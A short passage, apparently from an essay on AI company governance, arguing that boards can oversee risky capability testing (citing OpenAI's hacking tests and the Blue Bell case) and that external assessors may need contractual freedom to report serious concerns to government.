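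A board can prevent its own company from causing a disaster by mistake without a theory of how much risk humanity should bear. For example, a better-informed committee could have asked OpenAI's staff to wait before resuming the hacking tests in July. In the Blue Bell case, the Delaware Supreme Court likewise expected directors to do their own part for food safety, whatever government inspectors did.

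If Tallarita is right, some of what the assessors learn has to reach people outside the board. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors take particularly serious concerns to a government body when the company's own governance has failed to deal with them. The assessors' contracts would have to permit this in advance, because a company that has just overruled its assessors is unlikely to release them from their duty of confidentiality.
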